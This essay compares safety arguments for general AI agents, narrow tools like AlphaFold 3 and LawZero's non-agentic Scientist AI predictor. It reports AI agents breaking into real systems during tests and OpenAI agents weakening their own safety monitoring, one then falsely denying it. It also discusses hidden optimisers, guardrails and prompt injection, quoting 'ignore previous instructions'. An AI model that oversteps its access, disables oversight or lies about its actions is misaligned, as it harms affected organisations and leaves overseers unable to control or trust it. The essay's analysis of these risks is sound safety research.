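
If a system can only answer questions, a mistake about its surroundings leads to a wrong answer, which someone may notice before acting on it. The Claude models could choose their own actions and reach outside systems, so the same kind of mistake led to break-ins. Training a model not to attack real systems does little good when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one. This was a common-cause failure because one mistake both led the agent to the wrong target and disabled the safeguard that should have stopped it.

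Even a slight suspicion that the target was real should have stopped the models. An agent that sees a 1% chance that its target is real should still hold back if attacking a real system would do more than 99 times as much harm as finishing the exercise would do good. A practice exercise easily meets that condition.

Greater capability would not have helped, because the models were carrying out their assignment. A more capable agent with the same false belief could have carried it out further. An estimate of the catastrophic failure rate therefore has to include harm from tasks the agent completed successfully.

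CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, so the problem was not confined to one company's training methods. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender argue that the hacking incidents were security failures and that talk of rogue models shifts responsibility from companies to their products.

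The configuration mistake supports their argument, since the models could not have reached outside systems from a properly isolated test. But people will make such mistakes again, and a general agent should be able to recognise one when it has the evidence. A developer therefore has reason to train the agent better and also to isolate it, since only isolation works regardless of what the agent believes.

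OpenAI has described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot count monitoring as an independent safeguard if the agent can switch it off.

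### The case for general agents

The best argument for a general agent is that restricted systems fail too, often because nobody foresaw the situation they were in. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The software had no general intelligence or goals of its own, and it could not recognise that its orders made no sense for the firm. An agent with some grasp of the firm's purpose might have stopped within the first minute.

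A fixed rule can block legitimate actions as well as harmful ones. A payment module that can never send more than £500 a day will block a large theft, but it will also block payment for an emergency boiler repair that costs more than that. A designer can add an exception for repairs, but a fraudster can then exploit it. An agent that understands why the limit exists could ring the plumber, check the invoice and judge whether the payment is reasonable. If the module instead refers every hard case to the householder, the householder's mistakes count towards the system's error rate.

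Progress also gives developers a reason to wait for better agents before settling for restricted ones. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an agent with a constant failure rate would need about 22 months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99% of the time. With κ = 0.7, it would need about 31 months. Reaching one failure in a million would take between six and eight years. Building a special system may not be worth the trouble if a failure rate of a few per cent is tolerable and the failures can be reversed.

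Better performance is of little use if a developer has to teach good conduct one case at a time, but some experiments suggest that good conduct can generalise from training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

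By contrast, training directly on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits. This suggests a model can acquire something closer to a general disposition when its training explains the reasons for good conduct. Such a disposition could prevent harms its designers had not listed. It could also lower the share of failures that are catastrophic, which a longer time horizon does not do by itself.

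Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Writing for the team that studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, Jack Lindsey said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over and others do not. But a developer cannot assume that training has worked in situations where no one has checked it.

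That limitation weakens the argument from judgement at its most important point. An agent's judgement would be most valuable in situations that nobody listed, and nobody can test those in advance. Audits that differ from the training data give some indication of how a model will behave in such situations, but they sample only situations that auditors thought of. The break-ins show what can happen when the real situation differs from the one the testers had in mind.

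Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. These are opinions reported by journalists, not a measured failure rate. But the employees are closer to the unreleased models than any outsider, and their doubts make it harder to argue that more capable agents will become safe enough through ordinary development.

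### What a safety case for an agent can rest on

In a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that such harm would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is a model's understanding of what it is and where it is operating. Tests indicated that the model lacked at least one of these.

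Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent three months examining the argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised its clarity but rejected the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Their counter-examples were Knight Capital and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change that nobody had tried to hide. An agent with the same access could do similar damage by making a mistake.

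The reviewers also found that the case did not define "severe harm" or specify which tools came with the model. It covered "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant one research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search and Android. The case was also likely to expire, because developers are working to improve situational awareness, which makes models more useful.

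Since the break-ins, a developer would struggle to argue that leading agents are incapable of serious harm in cybersecurity. The case for an agent's safety has to rely on its good conduct, on outside controls or on both. Audits, alignment experiments and records of use can provide evidence about conduct, which may be enough where mistakes are tolerable and reversible. Where the catastrophic failure rate must be very low, the case has to rely mainly on controls.

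Suppose an airline wants no more than one catastrophic failure per million uses of an agent, and the agent's violation rate could be as high as 2% on the available evidence. At that rate, the airline meets its target only if at most one violation in 20,000 is catastrophic. An audit of a few hundred runs cannot show that the share is that low. The airline could instead cap the size of refunds, keep backups that the agent cannot reach, and put monitoring outside the agent's control.

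Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. Coding assistants became popular despite their errors partly because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. The airline could likewise require staff to approve any action that it cannot undo. This protects the airline only if staff catch the agent's mistakes. It also gives up some of the speed and independence that made an agent attractive, making the agent close to a narrow tool for those actions.

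## Narrow tools: safety from limited abilities

An airline can require staff to approve every irreversible action by its AI agent, but the agent could still take such an action if the rule failed. A narrow tool is safer because its designers never gave it most of the abilities a catastrophe would require.

Designers can limit what a system can learn by restricting its training data, and what information it has about a particular case by restricting its inputs. They can also limit the outputs it can produce and the actions it has permission to start. If these limits are tight enough, engineers can list the serious harms the system could contribute to and argue that it lacks the ability or the means to cause any others.

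This approach does not require anyone to understand the inside of a neural network. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that information missing from both a system's training and its inputs will also be missing from its outputs. A system can infer some things nobody told it, but it could not work out a Wikipedia article from physics data that contain no language. It will also reliably lack abilities far from its task, such as proving theorems if it was built for vision. Pressure to make the system cheap and fast helps too, since it discourages using computation for other tasks. The argument is persuasive for a network trained only on molecules, but much less so for a language model whose training text covers almost every subject, including hacking.

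*Safety Cases* (2024) compares a dangerous AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An infant cannot steal it even if nobody guards it, while an adult robber may be unable to steal it only because he is in jail. In an inability argument, the system is like the infant, so the argument must hold even if someone removes every restriction. To make this argument, a team lists the ways the system could cause a catastrophe and designs a safe stand-in task for each. It then trains the system on those tasks and checks that it still fails. The team must also show that this training would have revealed a hidden ability, that later changes will not add one, and that real attackers would not think of better strategies. A control argument instead relies on restrictions staying in place, like the robber's jail, so the developer must also stop anyone from stealing the model and running it without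 them.

### AlphaFold as a worked example

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. A protein's shape largely determines what it does in the body. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes how the user enters the sequence of each protein, DNA or RNA chain, any chemical modifications, and a text code for each small molecule. The program returns a position for every atom and estimates of its own error.

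The network learned from known structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. During training, it received atomic positions with random noise added and had to recover the true ones. To make a prediction, the network starts from noise and removes it step by step. According to *Analysing protein complexes in plant science*, the public server produces five predictions for each random starting point and shows the one it ranks highest, coloured by confidence. A researcher then decides whether to discard the prediction, test it in a laboratory or use it to design a drug.

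| Possible harm | Can AlphaFold 3 cause it? |
|---|---|
| Breaking into other computers | No. It returns atomic positions and confidence scores, and it never learned to program. |
| Manipulating or blackmailing its user | No. It produces no language and knows nothing about the user. |
| Making or releasing a pathogen | Not by itself. A person would need other tools, materials and a laboratory. |
| A harmful drug based on a wrong structure | Only if later experiments and clinical trials also miss the error. |
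| A dangerous protein passing a safety check | Yes, if someone relies on the prediction as the check. |

AlphaFold 3 is safe in most of these respects without being especially accurate. In tests on chains of sugars attached to proteins, it met the standard for a correct prediction only 42% of the time. An agent that failed so often could not be trusted with a bank account. But a failed prediction only gives a researcher an incorrect structure, so the share of failures that are catastrophic is tiny even though the overall failure rate is high.

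That share rises when people use the same predictions as a safeguard. Some safety filters for protein-design software predict whether a new protein would bind to human proteins as a virus does. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and two similar tools on known interactions between viruses and their hosts. The tools missed many of these interactions, even though they had been trained on many of the same viruses. None recognised any of four variants of the COVID-19 virus that laboratories had confirmed do bind. Four is a small sample, and a tool that catches half of such variants would miss all four about 6% of the time. But even that tool would be a poor defence against a catastrophe. The safety argument therefore has to specify what people will use the tool for, as well as what it can do.

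### Proposals to build tools instead of agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that even a very intelligent AI system could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. He described an agent as a program that calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but shows the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user, because it isn't instructed to bring about a result.

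Karnofsky's tool could have knowledge of every subject, so it is not narrow in the way AlphaFold is. The restriction applies only to its last step. In response to the objection that a planner must go out and gather data, he said the tool would treat its data as fixed and, if it needed more, explain what to collect and why. He also thought a tool could help improve AI systems through a process that stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool.

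Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky was criticising, answered that the last step is harder than it sounds. A useful tool has to choose which explanation to give, so its designers must specify what makes an explanation good. Judging explanations by whether the user ends up with a good result may favour false ones, and judging them by whether the user ends up with accurate beliefs creates other problems. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, gave a reader's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is certain, the patient commits suicide, and the prediction proves correct at no cost.

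This objection is strong against a system that models its user and chooses words for their effect, but weak against AlphaFold, whose designers trained it to match known protein structures and gave it no model of the user.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* extended the idea from single programs to an economy of them, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* summarises a service as something that delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. Translating a document and designing a spacecraft part are both services. Developing new services is also a service, so the collection could in time cover every task without any single agent doing everything. Developers would separate building systems from running them, which lets them test a stable product before release.

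Drexler also proposed a way to stop an advisory service from manipulating its clients. An adviser rewarded for results maximises this product:

expected result = probability that the client accepts × value if the client accepts

Suppose one plan is worth 10 and has a 50% chance of acceptance, while another is worth 6 and has a 90% chance. An adviser rewarded for expected value recommends the second plan, because its expected value is 5.4 and the first plan's is 5. The adviser could earn more by exaggerating the plan's benefits. If developers instead reward only the value a plan would have once accepted, the adviser recommends the first plan and gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler conceded that competition for users may still favour services that tell people what they like to hear.

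In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (breadth), and intelligence (competence at mental work). He would permit systems that have one of these to a high degree, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, carefully manage systems that have two, and prohibit systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts. His proposals include limits on computing power and strict liability for developers of systems that combine all three, who would pay for harm even if they had not been negligent. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt from strict liability.

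In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre wants to keep many tools that are broader than AlphaFold, including general systems at a human level. He accepts that his proposal would slow medical progress, but argues that humanity can wait for the remaining benefits, whereas it could not undo a disaster. The proposal depends on drawing its boundaries early enough. Since he wrote the essay, agents have become able to complete tasks that take a person a working week, bringing them closer to the combination he wants to prevent.

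### Danger within a single field

A narrow tool can still be dangerous in its own field. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that a malicious expert could develop a new bioweapon with a model that is powerful only in biology. Large cyberattacks do not require general intelligence either.

Developers have not restricted the riskiest biological tools more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. The survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could obtain it. Once a tool is open, its developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it, and so can't argue that the tool is safe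 because its use is controlled.

Defenders of narrow tools reply that a specialised system at least makes the danger easier to locate. A government can restrict protein-design software without affecting translation software, whereas a general model may combine both abilities. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes an option in which only researchers with relevant expertise would have unrestricted access to the riskiest biological tools. Aguirre would restrict the publication of powerful models much as governments restrict details of nuclear technology, because users can usually remove a published model's safeguards.

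This reply supports choosing a narrow tool over a general agent, but it does not show that the tool is safe. Narrowness also protects less when the tool's output needs little further work to cause harm. Someone who gets working attack code from a hacking tool may only have to run it, while misusing a protein structure still requires making something in a laboratory.

### Tools joined in a loop

Because Karnofsky cleanly separates calculating an action from carrying it out, a programmer can easily reconnect the two by replacing the instruction that displays a plan with one that executes it.

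The same can happen to AlphaFold without any change to the program. A language model proposes a protein, AlphaFold predicts its shape, a third program scores the result, and the language model uses the score to choose its next proposal. If the loop can also order materials, it pursues a goal through its own actions. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) already benchmarks how well language models use protein-design tools. Coding assistants have changed in a similar way. Delegation Risk Framework's *The Strong Tools Hypothesis* contrasts an assistant that suggests the next few lines with an agent that writes code, runs it and fixes the errors, although similar models can power both.

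Drexler warned that connected services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. But he argued that engineers can see and control the connections. They can record what passes between two components, limit how long a process runs or remove a link. A component also cannot pass on information it does not have. Karnofsky would let a tool take a small, fixed set of safe actions to collect data, and would add more only after experience showed that human review was unnecessary.

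These defences work while one organisation controls all the connections. A developer who publishes a tool cannot know what others will attach to it, and users have commercial reasons to remove a slow human step. The safety case therefore has to cover the assembled system, and someone must revise it whenever a new connection gives the system more power to act.

### Approval by people who cannot check

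A narrow tool's safety depends on the person who decides what to do with its output. If a tool makes a dangerous suggestion once in 1,000 uses and its user catches 99% of them, one gets through every 100,000 uses. If the user catches only half, one gets through every 2,000 uses. A user who reviews ten suggestions a day will see a dangerous one about every hundred days, and a long run of good advice encourages people to stop checking.

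People also cannot check some outputs themselves. Yudkowsky imagined a system that recommends a DNA sequence with the claim that the resulting protein will cure cancer. No human could tell by reading the sequence whether the protein would fold as intended. AlphaFold could now predict the protein's structure, but the user would have to trust that prediction as well.

AlphaFold's errors can be hard to notice. Abramson and colleagues explain that its predictions show sharp local detail even when the network has low confidence in the position of the larger parts. The new training method also made it prone to generating plausible but false structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. The developers greatly reduced this problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model, which showed such parts as loose loops, to the training data. *Structural bioinformatic studies of eight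 integral transmembrane NADPH oxidases* notes that the program still occasionally generates false structures.

The best remedy for over-trust is to give users a better basis for judgement than their own impressions. AlphaFold's confidence scores track its accuracy well, and a laboratory can test a predicted structure before anyone relies on it. Drexler suggested having separate AI systems criticise each other's proposals and giving people several options with their costs and risks. These checks take time, which some decisions do not allow. Yudkowsky pointed out that a car's stability control cannot wait for the driver's permission. Drexler accepted that speed will favour automatic control in missile defence and financial trading, but he expected people to keep control of strategic decisions, where they have time to think.

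Engineers also have no standard figure for how much safety human approval adds. Yudkowsky admitted in 2012 that he had made little progress in saying precisely what it adds. A developer who relies on approval would have to measure its effect, for example by inserting known errors into the tool's suggestions and counting how many the users catch.

### A general model with one job

Drexler expected specialised systems to do most of the work, but developers now often take a general language model and instruct it to do one job. A model instructed only to translate keeps everything else it has learned. A user may get it to ignore the instruction, and someone who obtains a copy of the model can delete the instruction or retrain the model.

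*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of an inability argument that relies on training the model to refuse harmful requests. Refusals in tests don't show that the model lacks the ability, so they cannot support a claim about what the model could do after modification.

Limiting a system's outputs is a better defence than instructing the model. In the household example, ordinary code could accept only a payee, an amount and a date from the invoice reader and reject everything else. The model could then do almost nothing with its knowledge of hacking, although a wrong payee could still send money to a thief. Drexler made a similar case for translation, a limited task that benefits from wide knowledge of the world. But a translation is free text, and an error in a military message could be disastrous. Designers can therefore judge the danger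 better from the range of possible outputs than from the name of the job.

Developers can also train a smaller model on the task alone, which removes some knowledge instead of blocking its use. This makes it easier to argue that the model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, but it may perform worse on unusual cases.

### The failure rate that remains

Aguirre holds that a guarantee should consist of a probability and a reason to believe it. A tool's narrowness can be a good reason to dismiss whole classes of failure, but it doesn't establish how likely the remaining failures are.

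If an agent could cause a catastrophe in 20 separate ways, each with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per use, its total probability of causing one would be about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per use. A narrow tool that removed 19 of those ways would have a probability of 10⁻⁸, which is 20 times lower but still 10,000 times higher than a limit of 10⁻¹². The improvement would be smaller if the remaining way were the most likely of the 20.

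We can rule out a harm more confidently when a system lacks the ability to cause it than when permissions block it. No configuration mistake could give AlphaFold the ability to write an email. But one wrong setting can give a general model access that its permissions were meant to block, as happened when Claude models broke into real systems during tests. A risk estimate for such a model therefore has to include how often its restrictions fail.

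For the harms that remain, a developer has to estimate how often the tool errs and how often later checks miss the error. The tool's error rate is easier to estimate when it has a single well-defined task, because testers can compare many outputs with known answers. Misuse is harder to estimate because it depends on who has access and what they want.

Inability arguments also fail well before a system can do most jobs. *Safety Cases* estimates that a system that could automate half of all mental work, measured by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities. A developer who wants a system with very broad knowledge therefore needs another reason to believe it is safe.

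## Non-agentic predictors: safety from having no goals

A system with very broad knowledge might still be safe if it had no goals to use that knowledge for. This hope motivates proposals for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, note that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence once it existed. But even a contained system has to give people its answers, and an answer can change the outcome it predicts.

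Suppose depositors read an oracle's estimate of the chance that their bank will fail this month. If the estimate is 2%, they stay calm and the chance really is 2%. If the estimate is 99%, they start a run on the bank, which raises the chance to 99%. Both estimates are accurate, but the expected squared error is lower for the second (0.0099) than for the first (0.0196). If developers rewarded the oracle for accuracy after the event, they would therefore be training it to give the estimate that causes the run.

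Researchers call this problem performative prediction. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. He does this because he gains from being right and can influence the result, so better information would not stop him.

### How training creates unintended goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build a predictor that gains nothing from influencing events. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he traces the recent misbehaviour of AI agents to two parts of their training.

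Developers first train a language model to imitate human writing. People write to persuade, to sell and to protect themselves, so a model that imitates their writing also reproduces some of their aims. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make certain behaviours more likely, rewarding correct answers, completed tasks and responses that human raters approve of. After training, the model no longer receives rewards but still tends to behave in the ways that earned them.

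Approval is a vague target, and a model can earn it by flattering raters or withholding information from them. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a system may pursue both without being asked to. Bengio expects such behaviour to become more serious as models grow, because a larger model trained for longer is better at finding ways to reach its goals.

He presents these ideas as hypotheses, and their support is uneven. The evidence for imitation is fairly good. LawZero cites a finding by Anthropic that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes a model more likely to behave that way, and Kutasov and colleagues found that training on stories about well-behaved AI systems had the opposite effect. The 2026 break-ins fit the idea that rewards for finishing tasks encourage recklessness. But the Claude models also had a false belief about where they were,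 which a system without goals could have too.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a mixture of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the actions open to a system. A system is goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess engine, for example, favours winning. An image classifier has no preference if it only learns to match its data, but it acquires one if its designers count errors on one class double. LawZero wants a system with as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and no goals.

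### Learning from what people say without imitating them

LawZero calls its design Scientist AI. The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. For "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05.

Before training, software rewrites all the source material as two kinds of statements. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems become plain factual statements. Almost everything else becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualization. For example, the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a true record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025.

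If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them, while the Predictor would mainly learn more about the people who make such claims.

A system trained only on such records could still learn to predict what people say while learning little about what is true. Whenever a record says that someone claimed X, the system must therefore assign a probability to "X is true" as a possible explanation. A component called the Explainer proposes other statements that might help, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch, which could justify more confidence than the Predictor's immediate guess.

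Bengio and colleagues expect factual explanations to prevail because one fact can account for many records. If a compound is poisonous, that explains the hospital reports, the warning labels and the complaints. The argument is weaker where nearly all sources repeat the same mistake, because a shared mistake also explains many records. They treat their expectation as an assumption to test, for instance by checking that an answer stays the same when someone rephrases or translates the question. They also specify what contextualization must achieve but don't give a finished method for it.

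### The honest answer as a Bayesian posterior

Training aims at a Bayesian posterior, the probability a statement deserves after all the evidence has its proper weight. The calculation starts from a prior, P₀, which gives some probability to every causal model of the world that the system can express and favours those with short descriptions. Adding a dataset Dₙ of n records gives the posterior probability of a statement y in a context x:

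Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its safety valve never sticks, and the probability that the valve is good was 50% before the claim. Every maker of a good valve would make this claim, but so would 80% of the makers of bad ones, so the claim raises the probability only to 56%. If the valve then passes a laboratory test that 95% of good valves and 5% of bad ones pass, the probability rises to 96%. A model that imitated the manufacturer's brochures would learn to write that the valve never sticks.

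In this design, an answer is honest if it depends on the prior and the data, not on the effects of giving it. An honest answer can still be wrong. Calculating the posterior exactly is also infeasible for a model of the whole world, so the trained Predictor, Q, only approximates it.

Bengio and colleagues show that unjustified confidence becomes rare if Q converges on the posterior as training continues. Under one setting of their definition, confidence is unjustified when Q assigns a statement a probability above 95% and the posterior assigns it less than 90%, or when Q assigns it less than 5% and the posterior more than 10%. But the result covers only how often this happens across all the questions users ask. Q can still be overconfident on unusual questions, and a catastrophe may well begin with one of them.

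### Training that ignores consequences

During training, the Predictor's score depends only on how well its answers fit a fixed dataset and the prior. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. It rules out rewarding a Predictor because its advice worked, or training several versions and keeping the one that did best after release. If an answer affects later events, developers can add records of those events to a larger dataset for a new training run, where they count as ordinary evidence.

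The ban on choosing between versions by their results would be easy to break without noticing. A company that trained ten Predictors and kept the one its customers liked best would bring back the reward for pleasing people, even if it didn't use customer feedback in training.

The Predictor must still be able to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, it would estimate the bank's chance of failure if the published figure were 2%, and if it were 99%. Training treats the published figure as imposed from outside and sends no signal back through it, so the Predictor isn't rewarded for choosing a self-fulfilling figure.

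The formal definition relies on symmetry. Let σ be any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. If J is the score that training tries to minimise, it is consequence-invariant when a Predictor and its relabelled twin always score the same:

J(Q) = J(σQ)

A score that rewarded a Predictor for bringing about heads would break this rule, because the twin would bring about tails and score worse.

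Bengio and colleagues illustrate the protection with a point that moves left or right along a line at random, with published predictions influencing each step. If the Predictor treats left and right symmetrically, any pull towards a spot on one side comes with an equal pull towards the matching spot on the other, so the Predictor cannot steer the point to either spot from every starting position. It could still steer the point to the centre, which is its own mirror image.

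This limitation matters outside the example. "The operators keep the system running" and "the operators shut it down" are not obviously symmetric, so it is unclear how much the symmetry rules out in that case. The paper says the protection grows with the number of relevant symmetries, but it does not work out how many there are in realistic cases.

### A guardrail that withholds answers

A scaffold sits between the Predictor and its users. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts each probability p to log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by a set threshold or more, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

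LawZero imagines a user who asks whether three steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the recipe would work and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1% (a number added here for illustration), releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by about 42 and raise the log-odds by about 3.7. The scaffold would withhold the answer.

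To keep the logarithms finite, the calculation treats every probability below a chosen floor as equal to the floor. With a floor of 10⁻⁶, an increase from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁷ would count as no increase. Developers who tolerate only a very low failure rate would have to set the floor below that rate, and they would need a reason to trust the Predictor's estimates of such small probabilities.

Small increases can also accumulate. If 100 answers each added 0.05 to the log-odds of harm and the effects summed, the odds would rise about 150-fold. Even for a perfectly honest Predictor, Bengio and colleagues must therefore assume separately that the released answers would keep the total increase within a limit they call A_safe.

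The rule also depends on it being safe to withhold an answer. A flight controller that stops responding near the ground can cause a crash. The guardrail is also vulnerable to common-cause failure, because the same Predictor supplies the answer and estimates its danger, and one error can affect both.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even if training aims at an honest target, it might stop at a dangerous Predictor along the way. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing through the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the designated harm by more than A_safe compared with never answering. They measure the increase by the ideal posterior and not by the true state of the world. Their central theorem is:

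probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms are defined using "loss bands", which group all possible Predictors by roughly how far they are from the posterior overall. Predictors in the same band make different mistakes. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band.

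All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Overall error | Dangerous share before training | Factor added by training | Dangerous share after training | Chance that training ends in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1% |
| Medium | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 200 | 10⁻⁹ | 9% |
| Small | 10⁻¹² | 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 90% |

Here R_shell is 5 × 10⁻¹² and C_bad is 200, so the bound is 10⁻⁹. The actual probability, averaged over the bands, is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The proof uses the same reasoning. If the dangerous share in every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, the average over all bands cannot be higher.

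The bound is a probability per training run, so it is not directly comparable to a limit per use or per flight hour. Every copy of a Predictor comes from the same run, so if that run went wrong, every copy would be dangerous.

The argument that R_shell is small applies to disasters that require many coordinated errors. In one example, a Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

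If errors are not independent, however, the share could be far larger. A network uses the same internal parts for many answers, so one flaw can produce thousands of related errors. The guardrail blocks a reply only if the estimated harm goes up, so a Predictor that gave every reply the same estimate would approve them all. Training should remove such a crude flaw, but a Predictor that overlooked only slow emotional harm might lose little accuracy overall. If one Predictor in a million within some band were dangerous because of that flaw, R_shell would be at least 10⁻⁶, regardless of how many users the chatbot had.

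The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariant training. If nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing harm, dangerous Predictors can become more common within a band only if being dangerous happens to correlate with something that training does favour. Coherent reasoning is one candidate, because training favours it for improving predictions and a long deception also requires it.

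An appendix combines these effects in one formula for each band:

ln(dangerous share after training) ≤ K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ

N is the number of error patterns that would lead to harm. K₀ measures how much the random starting point favours dangerous Predictors, and K measures how much training favours them. dΨ measures how rare each pattern is. Bengio and colleagues expect dΨ to outweigh the other terms, because d is roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer. They acknowledge that this advantage can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions along which networks vary easily.

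### What the paper excludes

The theorem covers only a Predictor whose own errors add up to the pursuit of a harmful outcome. Bengio and colleagues leave out:

- **Honest errors.** A Predictor may judge a dangerous drug safe because it had too little data or computing power.
- **Misuse.** A person may use accurate answers to do harm, or remove the guardrail.
- **Adversarial questions and prompt injection**, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the system reads. Contextualization should help, since "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that someone wrote those words, but the paper does not prove that this is enough.
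- **Agents built on the Predictor.** A safe component does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.
- **Hazards the data do not reveal.** If no record suggests that a chemical is toxic, even the ideal posterior may underestimate the danger.
- **A rigged prior or dataset.** Someone could choose either one so that honest answers lead to harm.
- **Several Predictors interacting.** Each could be safe alone without the combination being safe.

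Honest errors are the most serious gap when a single failure can be catastrophic. Suppose an agent proposes one catastrophic action per million uses, and an honest Predictor wrongly approves one in 10,000 of those. Catastrophes would then occur 10⁻¹⁰ times per use, which is 100 times a limit of 10⁻¹², even though the Predictor has no goals.

### Hidden optimisers, unspoken beliefs and self-fulfilling answers

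A network trained only for accuracy might still develop a hidden optimiser, an internal part that pursues its own goal. The optimiser could answer honestly in almost all cases and lie only when lying would serve that goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that a perfectly trained Predictor would match the posterior exactly and so could not lie in this way. In an imperfect Predictor, the optimiser would need a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare and which training penalises. They also require training to give real weight to questions about harm.

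That penalty may be very small. If a tenth of the training questions concerned harm and the optimiser lied on one in a million of those, it would lie on one training question in ten million. The reply therefore depends mostly on dangerous Predictors being rare in the first place.

A model may also contain knowledge it cannot put into words. AlphaFold 3 has learned a great deal about protein structure, none of it as sentences. A Predictor might represent a danger internally in a way that no plain-language question would reveal. Researchers call the task of extracting such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge".

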